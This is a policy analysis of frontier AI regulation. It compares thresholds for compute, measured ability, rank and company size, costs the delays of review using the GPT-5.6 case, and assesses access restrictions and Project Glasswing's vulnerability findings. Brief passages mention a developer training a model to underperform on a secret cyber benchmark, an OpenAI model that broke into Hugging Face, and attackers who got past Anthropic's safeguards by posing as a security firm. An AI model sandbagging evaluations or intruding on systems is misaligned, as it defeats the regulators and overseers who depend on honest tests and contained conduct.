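One such method is reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and does better on many tasks when it has more time. This extra computing doesn't count as training. An attacker can therefore get more ability from the same model by using more computing. AISI saw Mythos Preview's scores keep rising up to the limit on its computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system might run dozens of small models in parallel, each well below the threshold, and nobody has shown that this is safer than one large model.

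Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computing for them cost at least $5 million. Legislators removed that clause, which CSIS notes would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

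Distillation also shows how hard it is to define training. A developer may use one model to write millions of practice problems for the next, and legislators have to decide whether that computing counts toward the threshold. They also have to decide whether to count failed runs that restart from a saved copy, and experiments that add nothing to the final model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just under a threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits. California's law resolves some of the ambiguity by counting later rounds of training on the same model, which is sensible because these rounds now use a much larger share of the total computing than they did in 2023.

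Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but still want one as an easy first filter. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* therefore recommends compute as an initial way to pick out models for closer examination.

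A first filter should be set low because nobody looks again at the dangerous models it misses. The EU's lower threshold suits this purpose better than California's, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. However, the EU applies its full set of duties to models that cross the threshold, instead of only examining them more closely. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

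California has no comparable way to reach a smaller model. When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he objected that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A draft of S.B. 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, leaving legislators to decide whether to cover them. The version Newsom signed in 2025 omits that clause and uses the same 10^26 figure as the bill he vetoed.

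### Measured ability

The federal framework starts from what a model can do, as measured by the classified cyber benchmark set up under Executive Order 14409. Its main advantage over counting operations is that it can catch a small model that is very good at hacking. It can also leave out a huge model that only makes videos.

The disadvantages come from having to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it. A developer can't be sure of the score until training is nearly finished. It also can't run the test itself, because the benchmark is secret. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that developers are meant to ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. A company that would prefer not to qualify could avoid asking, submit the model with poor tools, or train it to do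 badly on tasks that look like the benchmark. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them. In addition, the score covers only cyber abilities, so it can't be used to judge biological risks.

A fixed ability threshold becomes outdated as more models reach it at lower cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a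 year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

If the cost of hacking fell at the study's average rate of 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. But the study did not include hacking, and it measured the cost of using models, not the cost of training them. It supports the argument against compute thresholds only indirectly, since models that are cheap to run are often small ones that took less compute to train.

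Prices have fallen much more slowly by other measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models use more tokens. Zhu's estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions had probably leaked into training data changed the rate considerably but barely changed the ranking of the models.

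The two studies address different questions. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that could do a job, which is closer to what a criminal planning one particular attack would look for. Zhu's cost per task is a better guide to long attacks that need many attempts. Either way, a model that only meets an old capability threshold may add little risk once several others have passed it, particularly if people can download some of them. Officials would then need to raise the threshold or accept that most of their reviews cover models that change the risk very little.

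### Comparison with the best models

A relative threshold adjusts automatically as models get larger, so legislators don't have to keep changing a number. Epoch AI uses one in its research, defining a frontier model as one that ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out. Such a rule covers about the same number of models at any one time, so testers are less likely to be overwhelmed.

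However, a model's rank doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A top-five rule would miss one model if six companies built dangerous ones in the same month, and would still give testers five models to examine if nobody had built one. The bigger problem is that a model released in 2027 with exactly the hacking ability Mythos had in April 2026 would probably no longer count as one of the best, although it could take over the same undefended networks. Exempting it would be reasonable if defenders had since repaired their systems, or if equally good models were already free to download, but nobody could tell from the ranking whether either had happened.

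The federal framework reportedly combines a relative definition with measured ability. It covers models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that the government and developers might interpret the phrase differently. They expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. A company just behind the leaders can therefore argue that its model isn't state of the art. It could also keep its best model for internal use and release a slightly weaker one.

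### Company size

New York has adopted a revenue test similar to California's $500 million threshold. A bill pending in Michigan would instead apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure is aimed at models like R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained for about $6 million.

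Company accounts are much easier to check than training compute, and accountants already audit them. A firm could try to stay under a revenue or spending threshold by dividing the money among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and California's law adds affiliates' revenue together. These thresholds also go out of date slowly, although more companies will cross a fixed sum as the industry grows.

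A company's revenue is only loosely related to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet has almost no revenue, so a revenue threshold would miss it even if it were training one of the world's most capable models, though a spending threshold would catch it. Neither threshold would catch a small team that takes an open-weight model and improves its ability to design pathogens.

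| Threshold | How officials measure it | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Company records, or estimates from parameters and tokens | Distil a larger model, rely on reasoning during use, dispute what counts as training | Covers more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones |
| Measured ability | Scores on a test | Test with poor tools, train the model to score badly, or avoid looking | Covers more models as ability gets cheaper |
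| Comparison with the best | Rank or score against current models | Hold back the best model, dispute the ranking | Keeps pace with the field but drops older dangers |
| Company size | Revenue or spending in the accounts | Split the business into several companies | Slowly, as more firms grow past the line |

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as organisations, whichever models they build. This goes further than adding a revenue test to a compute threshold. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, before joining the Trump White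 House as an adviser.

Their argument rests partly on a comparison between drugs and banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They supervise a whole bank because a failure elsewhere in the business can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer resembles a bank in this respect. It constantly updates its models, connects them to new tools and relies on its own staff to watch for misuse. If a spy steals the company's methods, or an employee sabotages its monitoring, the danger has little to do with any one model.

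Covering the developer rather than each model also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer would report on its models' abilities at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to make them substantially more capable or risky. The reports could include models it uses only internally, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

Ball repeated this argument in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter in June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI. He expected the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, including Mythos's, to fall sharply within 6 to 18 months. Developers may also soon have models whose weights change daily or differ between users, which would make a per-model threshold almost impossible to apply.

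The case is strong for audits, security rules and incident reports, which concern what a company does all year, but weaker for a review before release. Officials who know which companies to watch still have to decide which releases to hold for 30 days, and "substantial" ability or risk is no easier to define than a dangerous model.

The most serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that a dangerous release may come from a small firm or a foreign developer. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, covering the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They would invest heavily in protecting essential systems, and they doubt that limits on who may own a powerful model would work without close international cooperation.

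This is already a practical problem for cyber risk. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that produced cheap attacks on Firefox, comes from a Chinese company, so a spending threshold for American companies would not cover it. The threshold would also do nothing about open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip, and Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less.

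### The exemption for open models

The federal framework exempts open models. On 4 August 2026, officials briefed staff from leading AI companies on the text, and reporters soon learned the main points. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would concentrate on the best American products and exempt a growing class of cheaper, open ones. Ramkumar wrote that the exemption applies to open models made by US companies, and named Nvidia as one of their developers.

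There is a reasonable case for this. Open models do not yet match the best closed ones, so the marginal risk from releasing one is usually smaller. Many American developers of open models compete with free Chinese models that the framework can't cover. A delay would handicap these developers without keeping the same abilities from anyone who could download a Chinese equivalent. Smaller developers would also find a month of secure testing harder to afford than OpenAI would.

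But these arguments mostly justify leaving out weak models, which the "state-of-the-art" requirement already does. The exemption changes the outcome only when an American open model is good enough to qualify. A review would be most useful in that case, because nobody can recall the model after its release. The exemption also lets a developer avoid review by publishing a model's weights. The leading laboratories are unlikely to do this while they earn billions from selling access, but a company that makes its money from chips or advertising might.

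Open-weight models that are exempt at first might face review later if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Later review would help only if officials noticed the improvement before the developer released the weights, and an exempt developer has no duty to show officials its model.

Smaller and open-source companies had the most at stake but little chance to raise such problems. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left them out of the briefings. The coalition that asked the president to publish the framework argued that this secrecy favours the biggest laboratories. Secret rules are less of a threat to a company that is exempt from them, but it still can't tell how capable its next model could be before officials reconsider the exemption.

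## What testing and delay cost

In the cost-benefit formula, the burden of a measure consists of compliance (C), delay (D × t) and false blocks (q × B). Compliance takes staff and computing. During a delay, the developer loses sales and the public waits for a better model, and the harm is greater if nobody knows when the delay will end. Rules can also discourage small firms from entering the market. People who argue about "the cost of regulation" often combine these burdens, but a month's delay can cost a developer more than a hundred times as much as the paperwork.

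### A company's loss and society's loss

Suppose a review holds back a model for two weeks and the developer misses $150 million in sales. Most of its customers will keep using an older model or buy from a rival, whose gain offsets part of the developer's loss. Society loses only the difference in the value of the work done, after subtracting running costs. If the new model would have done $300 million worth of work at a running cost of $100 million, and the substitutes do $260 million worth at a cost of $90 million, society loses $30 million ($200 million minus $170 million). The prices customers pay don't affect this figure, because a payment only moves money from one party to another.

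The loss is larger if the developer would have spent the lost profit on useful research that nobody else will do. An American official might also count profit that moves to a Chinese company as a loss, but has no reason to count profit that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic.

A month's review of one model withholds only its improvement over the models people already have, so the total value of AI is a poor guide to the cost of a review. In a study of S.B. 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, Encina Advisors (2024) quote a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually add 7 per cent, or almost $7 trillion, to annual GDP. A month of that would be worth more than $580 billion, but this is the value of AI as a whole rather than of one model's improvement. If every new model waits a month, the public is always a month behind, but the gap doesn't grow with each release unless the reviews also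 slow work on the next model.

### Staff, paperwork and tests

The most detailed cost estimate for Europe is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It assumes that a developer hires five extra people for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pays outside evaluators twice because the model fails the first time, and sets up documentation and quality controls. The figures come from public data, expert interviews and the costs of similar checks on products such as cars and medical devices.

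For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked leading chatbots to read the state's RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Rinehart's employer, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had published a similar exercise for a proposed federal rule on reporting AI development. The table converts hours into a share of spending using a generous rate of $300 an hour and OpenAI's research and development spending in one year, which was $5 billion or more according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

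| Rule | Estimate | Share of a developer's spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Parliament's draft of 2023 (The Future Society) | €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, €1.4 million for one with 10^26 | 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in the model |
| New York, bill of June 2025 (Rinehart) | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Under 0.02% of research and development |
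| Proposed federal reporting rule (AEI) | 333 hours officially, 280 to 1,140 according to chatbots | Under 0.01% of research and development |

The European percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. Compliance would have come to about 2.5 per cent of one year's staff costs for GPT-4. An average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on all its regulatory tasks, according to a study cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The rules would therefore have meant noticeable extra work for GPT-4's staff but barely changed the cost of the model.

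The Future Society's estimate also covers an early draft of the Code of Practice, not the version developers can sign today. The current code gives no estimate and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Developers can decline to follow the code, but the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, say they may then face more requests for information and access.

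Some estimates for the AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could be up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate covers AI systems in general, most of which cost far less than a frontier model. A compliance bill of €400,000, the paper's upper figure for some types of system, would be 17 per cent of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 per cent of the cost of a €2 billion one.

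The chatbot estimates are weak evidence. For the federal rule's first year, the chatbots estimated 1,140, 380 and 280 hours. Only one of these is much higher than the official 333, although AEI concluded that chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did. The New York bill also still required outside audits at the time of Rinehart's exercise. Legislators later brought it closer to California's law and capped penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

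Estimates of the cost of complying with California's bills are harder to find. S.B. 53 has much the same core duties as the amended New York law. If complying with it cost as much as Rinehart's highest first-year figure, about $843,000, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.17 per cent of that revenue. Companies of roughly that size are the smallest to face the heavier duties. A company that follows the EU code might need to do little more, since OpenAI (2025) told California that the code's requirements were similar to many the state was considering.

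S.B. 1047 would probably have cost more. CSIS notes that it placed duties on auditors and providers of computing power as well as on developers. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists yearly reviews of safety procedures, and fines that started at 10 per cent of a model's training cost if a violation led to harm. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Even if compliance had cost $5 million, several times The Future Society's highest figure, it would have added 5 per cent to the cost of training the cheapest covered model and 0.25 per cent to that of a $2 billion model.

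These estimates mostly leave out the cost of computing. The 700,000 chip-hours that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. OpenAI had its own reasons to do this, so a regulator should count only the testing a company would not have done without the requirement. It should also count the government's costs. If CAISI spent its whole $15 million budget on ten reviews a year, each would cost taxpayers $1.5 million.

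### Small firms and the edge of a threshold

Fixed costs burden small developers most. In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs as a share of investment are 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. If the same rules applied to a start-up that spent €5 million on a model, compliance would add about 16 per cent to that cost. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this by exempting small firms. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

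Exempting small firms from rules can give them a reason to stay small. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. It estimated that the rules reduced economy-wide innovation by about 5.4 per cent, although the loss was in small improvements rather than major breakthroughs.

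The French result is good evidence that firms respond to thresholds, but the percentage doesn't apply to AI. A developer with almost $500 million in revenue has little reason to stop growing to avoid $843,000 of paperwork, though it has much more reason to avoid a threshold that triggers a delay of unknown length.

The evidence from data protection is more alarming. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third, and that new apps appeared at half the previous rate. The estimate of consumer benefit doesn't count the value of better privacy. The GDPR also covered hobbyists and tiny companies as well as large ones, so the findings are a strong warning against applying frontier rules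 to every developer but only a weak argument against applying them to ten.

### What a day of delay costs

Delay costs a large developer much more than compliance does. Ball, who had already announced that he would join OpenAI when he wrote *What Should Be Done*, argues that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months after a broad release. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay cuts into an already short earning period.

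Ball gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer invests €2 billion in a model, roughly The Future Society's figure for the largest model size, and recovers half of that evenly over the first 120 days. It would recover €8.3 million a day, about six times the total compliance cost.

This is close to a worst case, because much of the €2 billion pays for chips that the developer will use again. In the example, rivals also release their models on schedule. If they had to wait equally long for their own reviews, the developer's earning period would start and end later but last just as long. Ball's argument is therefore strongest when officials delay one company but not its competitors.

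The cost of delay helps explain why companies fought over the length of the federal review. In the example, a developer would lose up to €750 million from a 90-day delay, €250 million from 30 days and €117 million from 14. Some industry officials wanted to cut the review from 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and the order he signed in June set the review at 30 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey still called the change "a minor win for the tech industry", because most of the draft survived.

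Drug approval provides the best evidence on what the public loses by waiting. A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to medicines saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe could have taken at most about 56,000 years.

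Those numbers don't apply to AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no good alternative, whereas a customer waiting for a new model still has the old one. A regulator can also stop sales of a harmful drug but can't recall an open-weight model. The method of speeding up approval does apply to AI, because adding reviewers can shorten the wait without weakening the tests.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

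GPT-5.6 is a good case for measuring a delay because OpenAI disclosed its original plan. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In a post that day, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later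 than planned.

At €8.3 million a day, the delay would have cost OpenAI almost €110 million. It also made customers wait for a cheaper model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 therefore missed about $2,200 in savings during the delay. If Terra also costs half as much to run, society lost that amount. If OpenAI was instead accepting a smaller profit, the delay only left the money with OpenAI rather than its customer.

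Customers who wanted the most powerful model had few alternatives at first, because the government had also restricted Anthropic's Fable. The government eased those restrictions about a week before GPT-5.6 came out (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Fable was then a close substitute, and some people who had tested both models preferred it (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

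Some of the 13 days were useful, because OpenAI continued its own testing and asked its partners where the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussions with officials, and later called the process very productive. He had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Outsiders can't judge how much the delay improved safety without knowing what the changes were.

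Uncertainty about the release date also made planning harder. Altman told employees that he hoped for a wider release a "couple" of weeks later, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. He turned out to be right, but nobody could count on it. If a review always takes 15 days, a developer can use the chips it has reserved for the launch on other work until the review ends. If the review is equally likely to take no time or 30 days, the average is still 15 days, but the developer has to keep the chips ready or risk launching without enough of them.

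In June, Ball predicted that the government would refuse every request for a broad release until it had a safety standard. That prediction was wrong, since GPT-5.6 came out more than three weeks before the federal framework was due. His complaint that nobody knew the requirements was sounder. The White House denied approving anything, so other developers couldn't learn from the case what would satisfy it. Representative Josh Gottheimer told Axios there was "far too much confusion" about the process.

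### When a review adds no delay

A developer has plenty to do between having a model that works and releasing it. It tests the model, strengthens the safeguards and prepares the computers that will run it. A government review adds no delay if it finishes before this work does:

added delay = the larger of 0 and (s + R − P)

Here P is the number of days the developer needs to prepare for release once it has a version that others can test, s is how many of those days pass before the review starts, and R is the length of the review. With 40 days of preparation, a 30-day review that starts at once adds no delay. If it starts on day 25, it ends on day 55 and delays the release by 15 days.

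CAISI could probably have tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was still preparing it for the preview. OpenAI spent several weeks before the preview looking for weaknesses and strengthening the safeguards, and one outside tester said he had used the model for months. If CAISI had started its tests during that period, it might have finished many of them by 26 June.

A drawback of starting early is that the developer may change the model after the test. Officials could run the slow tests of ability on an early version and test only the safeguards on the final one. This would require more cooperation, and some late changes would still mean repeating a test. If the review finds a serious flaw, repairing it takes extra time, but that delay serves a purpose.

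Overlap will matter more as the other costs fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will cheaply take over much of the work of testing models, writing reports and corresponding with regulators. The paper suggests laws that take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. Automation will make required tests less burdensome over time, but it cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a month.

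### Whether delay hands the lead to China

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public closed models by about three months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber ability. The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 used up about a seventh of the three-month lead, and a 30-day delay would use up a third. The 90 days in the original May draft would have used up nearly all of it, so critics had good reason to worry. The real lead might be shorter, because a Chinese company could have a closed model better than its open ones.

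However, the three-month figure measures a lead in what the public can use. A review mainly delays sales, and the developer can continue training its next model during it. The US government already has access to the model under review, so delaying the public release doesn't have to delay the government's own use. A delay may even slow Chinese developers who train their models on the answers of American ones. But the federal framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, which could slow research that depends on that model.

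The stronger version of the argument is that AI companies could lose foreign customers. Ball points out that companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world. A bank in Brazil is unlikely to rebuild its software around a Chinese model because of a two-week delay, but it might if Washington could cut off its access indefinitely. Open-ended restrictions on foreigners are therefore much more dangerous than a short review that applies to everyone.

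China's security assessments can delay its developers at home but leave them free to compete abroad. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen write that the Trump administration is still divided over whether to respond by freeing companies from regulation, taking control of AI for military advantage, or dealing with the worst risks first.

### Accidents and lost trust

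Supporters of review reply that an accident could slow the industry much more than a month of testing would. The Center for American Progress says the public increasingly distrusts AI and directs that distrust at data centres, which developers need. It admits that better rules for frontier models won't solve the problem on their own, since people also worry about their jobs.

Quality requirements account for an estimated 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 per cent of the cost of steel, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Critics of safety rules can cite these costs. Supporters can reply that American regulators tightened many of the rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so an industry that prevents its first serious accident may avoid decades of expensive regulation.

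The longer an accident would stop releases, the less a review has to reduce the chance of that accident to justify a delay. If an accident would stop one company's releases for six months, a 13-day review would save time on average only if it reduced the chance of the accident by at least 7 percentage points, which few single reviews could do. If the accident would stop five companies for five years, a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points would be enough. The reply is therefore convincing for disasters that would turn the public against the whole industry, but weak for an embarrassing data leak.

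Governments can also cause long interruptions when they have no agreed way to judge a problem. A source told Axios that officials might have avoided the export controls that took Fable off the market in June if they and the industry had shared a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

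## Restricting access: effects on defenders, researchers and open models

An access restriction lets some people use a model, or lets everyone use part of it, whereas a delay keeps the model from everyone outside the company that made it. The value of a restriction therefore depends on whether it admits the right people. Executive Order 14409 includes such a restriction in its partner stage, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that certain companies may get preferential early access to the most capable models. The fullest record of how a partner stage works comes from Anthropic, which voluntarily limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before the order.

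| Restriction | Whom it stops | Whom it burdens | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners first | Almost everyone, including most attackers | Defenders who are not on the list, and competitors of the chosen firms | Yes, by widening the list |
| Identity checks for sensitive functions | Anonymous attackers | Independent experts without an employer to vouch for them | Yes, even for a single user |
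| Filters that refuse certain requests | Casual misusers, and skilled ones until they find a jailbreak | Anyone whose legitimate work resembles an attack | Yes, by retraining the filter |
| Exclusion by nationality | Foreigners who give their real identity | Foreign customers and the foreign staff of domestic firms | Yes, but lost customers may not return |
| Withholding the weights | People who would remove the safeguards | Researchers who study a model's inner workings, and users who must keep data on their own computers | Yes, but a release of weights can't be |

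None of these criteria is reliable alone. The intruders in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case got past the company's safeguards by posing as a security firm, and a proper identity check might have exposed them. Nationality is the crudest criterion because it excludes a German hospital's security team but not a criminal in Ohio. Restricting access by nationality can also affect far more people than officials intended. According to CyberScoop, the export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to shut the model off for all users.

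Developers usually combine several restrictions. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which filters risky cyber and biology requests. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which allows more of these requests.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic argued in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

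In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

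In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. These companies have their own engineers to repair their code. Even so, pancake (2026) estimates in *Myths in R2Land* that the Firefox repairs took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

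Most partners don't publish their repairs, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest:

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
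|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers patched them, and the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before details of a flaw become public. Those 90 days are now over for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of them. The true share could be higher, since Anthropic may miss unannounced patches.

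VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes every flaw for which a project has released a repair, whether or not its maintainers answered the report. The higher count is the better measure of safety, but it is still low.

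VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. But a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because attackers have little use for flaws that most users have already repaired. Defenders don't always find flaws in time. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by October attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that Mythos had found in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program.

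A head start removes a flaw from attackers' reach only if somebody finds it, repairs it and gets users to install the repair:

share of flaws removed = share found × share repaired × share installed

Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws that attackers would later find, maintainers repair 12 per cent of those (about the share of reported flaws patched so far), and 75 per cent of users install the repairs. The head start then removes about 7 per cent of the danger. A model that found every flaw would raise this only to 9 per cent. Repairing half of the flaws found would raise it from 7 to 30 per cent.

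Two projects show the work that AI-generated flaw reports create for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had reported as confirmed, after which only one minor flaw remained. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. By contrast, the maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, who writes as pancake, found no false alarms among the scanner's 372 reports. However, pancake maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and radare2's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours.

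Checking reports before sending them helps. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner that verifies every finding first, and says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 problems it reported. Anthropic checks some of its findings in the same way, but says human review is the step that limits its pace. Money for repairs would help too. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, which pay for AI models to write patches but not directly for volunteers' time.

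So the head start helped companies with their own engineers much more than it has helped open-source projects. Extending it would give maintainers more time, but at the current rate the backlog would keep growing.

### Defenders who are not on the list

Anthropic wrote in June, when its programme had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Organisations outside the programme still benefit when a member repairs software they use. A small hospital, for example, is safer if its operating system has fewer flaws, but those repairs don't cover the hospital's own appointment system, which a local contractor may have written.

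Weaker models can help fix many flaws when more people have access to them. Within three weeks of launching a security tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, Anthropic reported that customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of open-source patches the company had counted by November. Customers were repairing their own code, which is much faster than asking a volunteer to do it, and the flaws may have been easier ones. Even so, a government that wants more repairs should want code owners to have these tools.

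Choosing who gets access also favours some companies over others. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with access can advertise protection that its competitors can't offer, however good their staff are. If officials help choose the partners, as they do under Trump's order, a company with friends in Washington has an advantage unrelated to security.

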